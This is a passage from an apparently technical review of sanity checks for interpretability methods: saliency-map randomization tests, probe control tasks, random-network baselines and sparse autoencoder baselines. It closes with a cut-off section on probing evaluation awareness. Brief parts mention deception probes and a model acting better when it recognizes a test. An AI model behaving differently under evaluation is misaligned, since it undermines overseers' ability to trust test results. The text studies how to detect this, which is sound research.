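Sometimes the group that has to stay together in a train-test split is larger than a document. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* used pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. With a random split, a probe's test accuracy was 0.244, far below chance, because each test example resembled a training example with the opposite label. Keeping pairs together raised the accuracy to 0.56. Bajwa and Poesio's deception data need the same precaution because each statement appears after both an honest and a deceptive prompt.

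Information can leak between training and test sets even when the examples are individual vocabulary entries. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained probes to recognize categories of words from the vectors that a small language model uses to produce its output. The vocabulary contains several versions of many words, such as capitalized and lowercase forms, and 37% of the positive test entries had a variant in the training set. Keeping all variants of a word in the same set lowered the median accuracy only from 0.874 to 0.841, but accuracy for one category, nouns for relations, fell to exactly 0.5 because the probe's earlier success had come entirely from variants of the same words.

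Confidence intervals should also group scores by document. Fifty documents of 400 tokens each provide 20,000 scores but only fifty independent texts, so a bootstrap should resample whole documents.

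## Randomizing weights and labels to check saliency maps

The tests for brain maps and token scores rearrange the model's output without changing the model. To test a saliency map, researchers usually randomize the model and compute the map again for the same image. If the map barely changes after the network has lost everything it learned, the map can't be explaining what the network learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two tests based on this idea. The first randomizes weights:

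1. Compute the map with the trained network.
2. Give the layer nearest the output new random weights and compute the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random. For Inception v3, a large image classifier, this took 17 steps.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

In a variant, the researchers randomized a single layer and left the others trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

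In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized over 95% of the new labels. This network can only guess the labels of images it hasn't seen. The researchers compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a CT scan's map looks the same whether the network was trained on correct or shuffled diagnoses, the map can't be showing how scans relate to diagnoses.

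"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared maps by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the values, and by the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches and equals 1 for identical maps. The paper also compared the directions of edges, using histograms of oriented gradients (HOG).

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
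|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in output per small change in the pixel | Changed | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's activations, enlarged to image size | Changed | Changed |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times the pixel's value | Signs changed, outline stayed | Signs changed, outline stayed |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient on the way from a blank image to the real one, times the pixel's value | Signs changed, outline stayed | Signs changed, outline stayed |
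| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Barely changed | Changed somewhat, but still highlighted most of the object |

Guided Grad-CAM maps, the product of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, barely changed when the network's weights were randomized.

Even in this first study, whether a method passed depended on how similarity was measured. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's did, yet Adebayo and colleagues list Grad-CAM as passing. For integrated gradients, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately when the maps kept their signs, but it stayed high when only absolute values were compared.

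### Why edges look convincing

Guided backpropagation produces maps much like those of an edge detector, a classical filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues showed that a very simple network with random weights can act as an edge detector too. A one-dimensional version is enough to see why. A filter with three weights slides along a row of pixels and computes

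$$z_i = w_{-1}x_{i-1} + w_0 x_i + w_1 x_{i+1} .$$

A ReLU sets negative results to zero, and the network's output is the sum of what remains. If $a_i$ is 1 where $z_i$ is positive and 0 elsewhere, the gradient at pixel $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\sum_i \max(z_i, 0) = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} a_{j-k}\,w_k .$$

Suppose the random weights are 1, −2 and 0.5, and a dark area of pixels with value 1 lies to the left of a bright area of pixels with value 5. Inside the dark area $z$ is −0.5, and inside the bright area it is −2.5. Both are negative, so the gradient is zero in both areas. Only the last dark pixel has a positive $z$, of 1 − 2 + 2.5 = 1.5. The gradient is therefore 1 at its left neighbour, −2 at the pixel itself, 0.5 at its right neighbour, and zero everywhere else. The map marks the edge even though the filter is untrained. With other weights, the gradient inside a uniform area can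 be nonzero, but it is constant there.

In a photograph of a bird, the strongest edges often run around the bird, so a person who expects the network to rely on the bird will take an edge map as confirmation.

Multiplying by the input has a similar effect. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the background pixels are zero, so gradient × input is zero there whatever the gradient is. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are 0 and the rest are 1, and we make two maps by multiplying the image by two independent sets of random normal numbers. Both maps look like the digit, even though no network was involved. Their absolute values have a correlation of 0.58, while their signed values have a correlation of zero on average.

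### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the failures came from the tasks. An MNIST digit is the only object in its image, so a random network might respond mostly to the digit, as a trained one should. Their maps could then be similar and both be correct. Many ImageNet photographs also have a single object in the middle. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images researchers use to compare maps.

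Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which only part of the image matters:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to say which digits were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition.
- They put two photographs side by side, one from each of two groups of classes. The label depended only on the photograph from the first group, so an espresso next to a baboon counted as "espresso".

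Guided backpropagation passed in every case. On the paired photographs, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's map highlighted both pictures. The plain gradient did equally well.

Yona and Greenfeld show example maps without similarity scores, and they cover only two methods. But the original claim was that guided backpropagation doesn't depend on the weights, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute that as a general statement. The counterexample doesn't make guided backpropagation safe on ordinary photographs, where a viewer still can't tell a trained network's map from a random one's. Yona and Greenfeld also accept that, given their result, the test gives no reason to prefer either method, since both can pass it.

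How much a saliency map changes under randomization depends on the network as well as the task. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues judged by eye how much maps changed for 15 detections. Guided backpropagation maps changed clearly with the detector EfficientDet-D0 and much less with Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs for guided backpropagation to modify, so the method simply gives the gradient. In Faster R-CNN, randomizing the weights produced a checkerboard pattern, which raised the SSIM between maps from the trained and randomized networks.

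### What remains when the top layers are random

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. An occlusion test blurs the regions with the highest saliency and measures how quickly the prediction weakens. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the neurons of each layer in proportion to their contributions, clearly beat the gradient methods under occlusion but did worse under randomization. Some of the researchers helped invent LRP and so have a stake in the outcome, but their arguments don't depend on trusting them.

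One argument is that parts of an accurate map should survive randomization of the upper layers because the lower layers are still trained. Write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ the randomized upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a patch of grass, $g$ can't respond to it whatever its weights are, so an accurate map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of channels has activations at least five times as large as those in another group of the same size, and random weights give the first group a positive weighted sum. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the second group's weighted sum will match or exceed the first's at most about 6% of the time.

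Skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. When the researchers randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, a network with such connections, its outputs still correlated strongly with the original ones. A saliency map that changed completely would have exaggerated the change in the network.

Recent results fit this account. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied the test to Aurora, a weather-forecasting model, randomizing from the output towards the input. The maps gradually became less similar to the originals, but they did not all collapse until the randomization reached the encoder and the layer that first processes the weather data. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomized four layers one at a time. The new maps had a correlation of about 0.1 with the original for three of the layers and 0.92 for the other. Randomizing only that layer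 might have suggested that the maps don't depend on the model.

### Noise, smoothness and the choice of measure

Binder and colleagues' other argument is that SSIM favours noisy maps. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. For unrelated noise the covariance is about zero. With the usual $C$ of 0.0009 for maps scaled from 0 to 1, and variances of 0.04, the factor is about 0.01. A "saliency method" that outputs random numbers would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave a lot like noise, so some of their apparent sensitivity may just be noise. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should depend on the weights, but think researchers should use the test only as a yes-or-no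 check and not to rank methods.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the earlier critique, introduces two revised tests. The smooth version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, and randomizes the network's layers from the input upwards. Gradient methods did worse, as expected. But the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise that averaging can remove explains only a small part of the gap.

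The efficient version doesn't compare maps directly. It randomizes the whole network and computes

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the new one, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values. A random network has nothing meaningful to explain, so its map should be more disordered. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. This test ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient methods, the reverse of the original result.

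The efficient test is quick and avoids SSIM, and *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (a 2025 paper on satellite and aerial images) uses it. But it has a serious gap for localized signals. It uses a histogram, which contains no positions, so moving every hot spot to the other side of the image leaves the score unchanged. In some of Hedström and colleagues' experiments, a random map also ranked slightly above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies) or one form of LRP. When they measured the tests' reliability, both new versions usually beat the original, but all the scores were between 0.52 and 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The maps from every saliency method they tried changed at least somewhat after randomization, so every method passed when the test was treated as a yes-or-no check.

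Choosing how to compare the maps is still a problem in 2026. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a vision transformer for medical images with a built-in saliency map. After full randomization, the top tenth of patches in the new map overlapped with those in the original by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance, so the hot spots had moved. Yet the two maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own would suggest that the saliency map had failed the check. The similarity was high because all the values are positive and fairly even. Two unrelated maps whose values vary by about 20% around the same average also have a cosine similarity of 0.96. People read these maps for their hot spots, so the overlap is the more useful measure.

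*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized only the last three layers. The maps from a variant of LRP barely changed by two measures (HOG about 0.99, rank correlation about 1.00) but changed a lot by SSIM, which was between 0.45 and 0.56. Even the high similarities may be partly legitimate, given the limited randomization and the objections from Binder and colleagues that the paper cites.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the calculations behind saliency maps rather than the maps themselves. Gradient and LRP methods work backwards from the output, and the paper treats each as a probability distribution over paths through the network. The distance between two distributions separated trained networks from randomized ones even where the maps looked alike. This is useful for checking whether a method responds to the weights, but it doesn't help someone who sees only the map.

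### Text and transformers

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan et al., 2021) applied the tests to a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. It compared integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input. For images, omitting the multiplication roughly halved the SSIM between trained and randomized maps. For text, omitting it made little difference, and both versions passed because the typical cosine similarity was near zero.

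The difference comes from how a token gets its score. A token enters the network as a vector of hundreds of numbers, and the method adds up the scores of all of them. Positive and negative terms largely cancel, and the vector has no visible outline that could remain after randomization. A method that fails on photographs therefore does not necessarily fail on text.

The text results are preliminary because the averages cover only ten examples. Individual comparisons are also unreliable for short texts. For two unrelated random maps of an eight-token sentence, cosine similarity has a standard deviation of about 0.35, so a single value of 0.3 or −0.3 could easily arise by chance. Many transformers use smoother functions instead of ReLUs, so guided backpropagation often reduces to the plain gradient in these models, as it did for EfficientDet-D0.

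*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that randomizing layers in vision transformers generally changed the saliency maps a lot. Maps from four methods changed more in the smaller of two transformers, while those from integrated gradients changed about equally in both. In the ResNets and DenseNets, maps from most methods changed more in the larger network. Model size therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a method will pass. Language-model researchers also use shuffled labels as a control for probes, as in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), but a probe is trained, which changes what the control measures.

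### Chest X-rays

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight saliency methods on two sets of chest X-rays in which radiologists had marked the correct locations. One set has outlines of pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), and the other has boxes around pneumonia. The classifiers used to produce the saliency maps were trained only on whether each image was positive.

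They measured localization by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a map that ranks every marked pixel above every unmarked one. They also scored an "average mask", made by averaging all the annotations from the training and validation images. This mask is the same for every patient and doesn't depend on any model.

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |
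| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |

Only XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image, did significantly better than the average mask. A doctor who ignored the other seven methods and looked where the abnormality usually is would have done at least as well on average.

For the randomization test, Arun and colleagues set a separate threshold for each method, equal to the average SSIM between its maps of two different images. This partly corrects for noise, because a noisy method also gets a low threshold. Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM passed on both data sets. XRAI failed on both, and the plain gradient failed on pneumothorax. In 2018, the plain gradient had passed and guided backpropagation had failed.

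The researchers also trained the same kind of classifier twice and compared the maps. XRAI was the most repeatable method, with an SSIM of 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia, and SmoothGrad was the least, at 0.176 and 0.270. All eight methods failed at least one of the four criteria, the fourth being agreement between different architectures. A good method should have a low SSIM after randomization and a high SSIM after retraining, but a smooth map tends to have a high SSIM in both cases. XRAI's smoothness may therefore explain part of its success on the retraining test and its failure on the randomization test.

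A repeatable saliency map doesn't necessarily follow the model's prediction. Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, altered chest X-rays so that a commercial prototype's AUROC fell by 8.6% while its saliency maps stayed the same. Experts correctly identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time.

### Sensitivity and location

XRAI's result also shows that a method can fail the test even though its maps depend on the trained weights. On both data sets, its maps located the abnormality significantly better with trained weights than with random ones, yet Arun and colleagues concluded from the SSIM test that XRAI doesn't depend on the trained weights. A failure shows that a map ignores what the analyst randomized only if the randomization really changed the network, and only as far as the chosen measure can detect changes in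 the map.

A pass shows that something in the map depends on the weights or labels, but that something could be noise. Guided backpropagation passed the SSIM test on pneumonia, yet its maps located pneumonia no better with trained weights than with random ones. SmoothGrad's maps were significantly worse at locating it with trained weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such methods, therefore treats both of the 2018 tests as necessary but not sufficient. A map of random numbers passes even though it locates nothing. The average mask fails by design, yet it locates a collapsed lung better than most of the saliency methods do.

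To test a claim about location, the analyst can keep the random networks but replace SSIM with a measure such as the overlap between the map's hottest pixels and a radiologist's marks. Each random network then provides one surrogate. Five surrogates, the number of seeds in *GeoXplain*'s full randomization, can't give a p-value below 1/6, but 19 can reach 0.05, and random networks require no training. The map should also score higher than the average mask, because a trained network can learn where pneumonia usually appears without finding it in a particular patient.

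## Random baselines for probes and sparse autoencoders

A saliency method applies a fixed formula to a network, so it can't show learned structure when the network is random. Probes and sparse autoencoders are trained on data, and they can learn even from a random network. A probe may do well on a trained network because of something the network learned, the words in the input, or the probe's own ability to memorize. To tell these explanations apart, researchers randomize the labels, the network, or part of the tool, then retrain the tool and compare the results.

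### Random labels for words

Early probes seemed to show that language models represent grammar. For example, a probe could read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with about 97% accuracy. But most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that recognized each word and memorized its usual label would also do well. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this:

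1. Give each distinct word one random label from the real task's set, and use it for every occurrence. If "dog" draws "verb", it is a verb everywhere.
2. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with these labels.
3. Subtract the accuracy on this control task from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Suppose the only labels are noun and verb, and the test has 1,000 words that all occur in the training data. In 50 places, a word has its less common label, such as "run" in "a morning run". A probe that memorizes one label per word gets 95% on the real task and 100% on the control task, where labels never depend on context, so its selectivity is −5 points. Another probe reads only a noun–verb direction and can't tell one noun from another. It gets 100% on the real task and about 50% on the control task, so its selectivity is about 50 points.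 The two probes work in very different ways, though their accuracies on the real task differ by only 5 points.

Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict 45 parts of speech from ELMo's first layer. A probe with a hidden layer, which is an extra processing step, is more flexible than a linear probe.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
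| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points of real accuracy and over 20 points of memorization. Even the linear probe memorized a lot, so using one is only a partial safeguard. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the usual way to constrain probes, did not reliably help. Smaller hidden layers and fewer training sentences worked better for this task.

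Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier for probes to decode from that layer.

### What selectivity leaves unclear

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the distinction between a probe finding information in activations and learning the task itself. They define probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much knowing an activation reduces uncertainty about a label. A better probe gives a tighter estimate, so they see no reason to weaken a probe to increase selectivity.

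Under this definition, whether activations contain information about grammar is a trivial question, as Pimentel and colleagues point out themselves. A model computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does, and they don't contain less unless two sentences happen to produce identical activations. The interesting question is how easy the information is to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues call for a more formal definition of that.

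Their alternative to a control task is a control function, which strips the activation down to something simpler, such as the identity of the word. If $T$ is the label, $R$ the activation and $c(R)$ the stripped version, the gain is

$$G = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If knowing the word leaves 0.3 bits of uncertainty about its part of speech and knowing the activation leaves 0.2, the gain is 0.1 bits. For part of speech, the estimate for BERT was higher than the estimate for the word alone in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words it was higher in every language, but by at most 12%.

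*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations can't encode the control task's random labels. The labels depend on word identity, which activations do carry, so a high control score may reflect how easy words are to recognize in that layer as well as how good the probe is at memorizing. In the paper, a probe that works by prompting the language model reached 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

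Selectivity also depends on how the probe is tuned. In the table, shrinking the probe's hidden layer nearly quadrupled selectivity while barely reducing accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Memorizing thousands of random labels takes a complicated probe, so the total is large even if accuracy is high. The paper reports that this measure doesn't need the same tuning.

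Given these objections, selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same layer. A low value is a warning, but it doesn't show that the property is missing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise treats low selectivity as inconclusive about what the probe used.

Random labels don't have to be assigned by word. For a heat map, position is often the bigger concern, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes controls for it. Its probes use activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching them (copying them into another run) will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could predict well by detecting only position.

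In one control, all activations at the same position get the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by decoding the position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between the labels and anything else in the activations. At the layers studied in the main text, probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled labels in all 50 cases, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model. The real probes therefore detect something besides position. The same shuffle would work for any probe with a label for each token.

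### Probes on random networks

A control task leaves the network intact. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* instead kept the real labels and gave the network new random weights 100 times, using each copy as one surrogate and training new probes on it.

One of these tests produced the BERT sentiment result mentioned earlier, in which every layer did better than guessing but none was distinguishable from the random networks. The test used 1,000 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. At an uncorrected 5% threshold, the result means that at each layer, at least five of the 100 random copies did as well as the trained network. The trained network's advantage tended to grow in the later layers.

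On part-of-speech labels for each token in 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. Their margin over the random copies was much smaller than their margin over always guessing the most common label.

These results seem odd if a random network is an empty one, but it isn't. Suppose a random network gives each word its own fixed random vector of length 1 with 768 entries, the size of BERT's activations. Two such vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a typical dot product of about 0.04. Now take the probe direction

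$$w = e_{\text{great}} - e_{\text{terrible}},$$

where $e$ is a word's vector. In a 20-word review that contains "great" once, that word adds about 1 to the total score, and the other 19 words together add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.22. The probe can easily tell that "great" is there, and it would give a review with "terrible" a score near −1. A trained probe can learn such weights for many words at once. Random layers blur the word vectors but don't erase them, partly because of skip connections.

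The sentiment probe on BERT predicts sentiment, but so far there is little evidence that BERT's layers help it do more than count words. If guessing gives 50% accuracy, a probe on a random network 74% and a probe on the trained network 80%, training adds 6 points. That is the relevant figure for any claim about what the model has learned, because the 30-point gain over guessing also reflects information that was already in the input.

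A small increment doesn't prove that the model lacks the property. A word's identity mostly determines its part of speech, so any layer has little room to improve on word identity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests contrasting part of speech with a task that a linear probe can't solve from the tokens alone. Bajwa and Poesio's statements about Pluto and other facts may not provide such a task, even though the same words follow an honest and a deceptive system prompt. Random attention also mixes earlier tokens into later activations, so a random network might carry enough of the prompt to separate the two versions. Running the probe on random copies of the model would show how well they separate them.

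### Where are these places?

A third experiment tested whether Pythia-160m, a small language model, represents geography. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations at their names. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input), and only the later layers were random.

Before any layer had processed the names, a linear probe on their embeddings explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates ($R^2 \approx 0.45$). Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered $R^2$ to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers gave a slightly higher $R^2$ than the random ones, and by the final layers the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above the random copies.

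A difference of 25 standard deviations may be a modest gain. If $R^2$ had a standard deviation of 0.004 across random copies, that difference would be a gain of 0.10. The z value depends on how much the random copies vary as well as how much the layers add, so the z value and the gain in $R^2$ both belong in a report.

The choice of null also changes what the 0.45 means. Training produced the embeddings, so the model learned the geography in them, even though the random copies have it too. It counts as an artifact only if someone uses the score to claim that the later layers compute where places are.

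### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders need no labels, so researchers judge them by how accurately they reconstruct activations and by whether a language model can describe what each latent responds to. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these measures can tell a trained model from a random one.

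They trained autoencoders on five versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

| Version | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| Trained | Everything |
| New random weights | Architecture; mean and variance of each weight matrix |
| New random weights, trained embeddings | The same, plus the embeddings |
| Before training | Architecture and the weights the model started with |
| Noise control | All trained weights, but each occurrence of a token enters as a new random vector |

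Only the noise control removes word identity. It gives "dog" a different vector every time the word appears, so no latent can learn to detect the word.

To score a latent, Heap and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model read the passages that most activated the latent and write a short explanation. The model then used the explanation to judge whether tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activate the latent. The researchers calculated an AUROC for 100 latents from each autoencoder.

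The trained and random versions of Pythia-6.9b had overlapping scores, while the noise control was near chance. A variant in which the Llama model only had to pick out the right passages gave similar results. Reconstruction quality was also much closer between trained and random models than between either and the noise control. The interpretability gap between trained and random models narrowed as models grew, which is a problem because people most want to use these tools on large models.

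The overlap occurs because a latent that detects only a token is easy to describe and predict, so it gets a good score. In a model with random weights, one latent responded to the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". In the untrained version, a latent responded to "trainers" whether the word meant tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the versions. For each latent, they calculated the entropy

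$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v ,$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $v$. (The base of the logarithm only sets the unit, here bits.) A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

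Entropy is not enough on its own, because the noise control also had consistently high entropy. Its latents responded to many unrelated tokens, and their explanations were poor. The trained model differed in having a group of latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. Anyone who finds a latent labelled "deception" can similarly check whether it responds to "lie" in "lie down" and to deception described without the word "lie".

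It is less clear why activations in random networks break down so neatly into latents. Language may already consist of sparse features that random layers preserve. If an input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of features, then multiplying it by random weights $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same sparse features along new directions. Random networks may also create sparse structure. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that even noise became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a small random network. They leave open which effect matters more.

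Some evidence supports the usual scores. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues found a clear gap between trained and random one-layer transformers in 2023, and that Karvonen and colleagues found autoencoders much better at extracting structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Their own study covers one family of models, and they don't claim that autoencoders fail to find learned features. Their result is about average scores, and a good average doesn't show that any particular latent reflects something the model learned.

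### Freezing half of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized the tool instead. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which decides how strongly each latent responds to an activation, and a decoder, which stores the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. They trained three restricted versions:

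- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and never change.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start random and can move, but their cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- Frozen encoder: random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.

The paper reports that such baselines match fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Sparse probing picks the single latent that best separates a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures its accuracy. Causal editing changes latents to alter one fact but not others, for example so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The causal editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the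 others stay the same.

The probing and editing figures come from different baselines. The full results for one type of autoencoder, BatchTopK, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B are less even:

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
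| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Each baseline scores best where its frozen part matters least. Sparse probing uses only the latents' responses, which come from the encoder, so the frozen encoder is a better control for it than the frozen decoder. The frozen encoder scores 0.638 and guessing gives 0.5, so a random encoder achieves a bit over 60% of the trained one's advantage over guessing. With over 70,000 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The trained encoder still scores higher, but the result suggests that many published probing scores look more impressive than they are.

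Causal editing has a similar problem. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, since it never changes the intended fact and always preserves the others. The frozen decoder's score of 0.554 is therefore close to that of an edit with no effect. On a later layer of Gemma and on a layer of Llama 3 8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54, including the fully trained ones. The baselines match the fully trained versions there, but probably because none of the edits work.

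The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest evidence for the paper's argument, but it is also the least random. A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to something learned, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only 0.02, so a latent can point substantially towards a real feature and still count as soft-frozen. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.95, the causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.712 and 0.681. It was 0.562 with completely frozen directions from the same kind of starting point. Much of the soft-frozen decoder's performance therefore seems to come from the small movements it is allowed, but Korznikov and colleagues emphasize how little the scores fell between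 0.8 and 0.95.

Their significance tests compared fully trained autoencoders with five frozen variants, across three layers and two types of autoencoder. The fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each comparison had only three training runs per version, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the versions perform equally well.

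The case against the standard score is stronger for interpretability. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90, with descriptions as abstract as "words expressing kindness". With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7. So a convincing description is weak evidence that the model uses a latent's direction, much as a crosscoder direction of length zero was weak evidence that a concept was new.

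### When the true features are known

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They could then check directly whether each feature had a matching latent.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents for each activation, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

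TopK's success didn't carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions were again competitive with the trained one. The artificial test may also be harder than real activations in one respect, since 20 active features share 100 dimensions, compared with about 160 latents for 2,304 dimensions in Gemma. The test still clearly shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without learning the right features. Rare features did worst, which matters for safety because the behaviours that monitors are meant to detect are usually rare.

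### A probe for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It worries safety researchers because a model that recognizes a test could behave better than it would otherwise. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang et al., 2025) trained probes for it on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and compared the chosen probe with several simple baselines.

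They obtained the probe's direction from pairs of short exchanges that ask whether the model is undergoing an evaluation, one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". Half of the correct options were A and half were B, so the letter alone couldn't explain the result. The probe scored a prompt by averaging its token scores. On a data set of test and deployment prompts, it compared with the baselines as follows:

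| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Random directions at the same layer | 0.517 |

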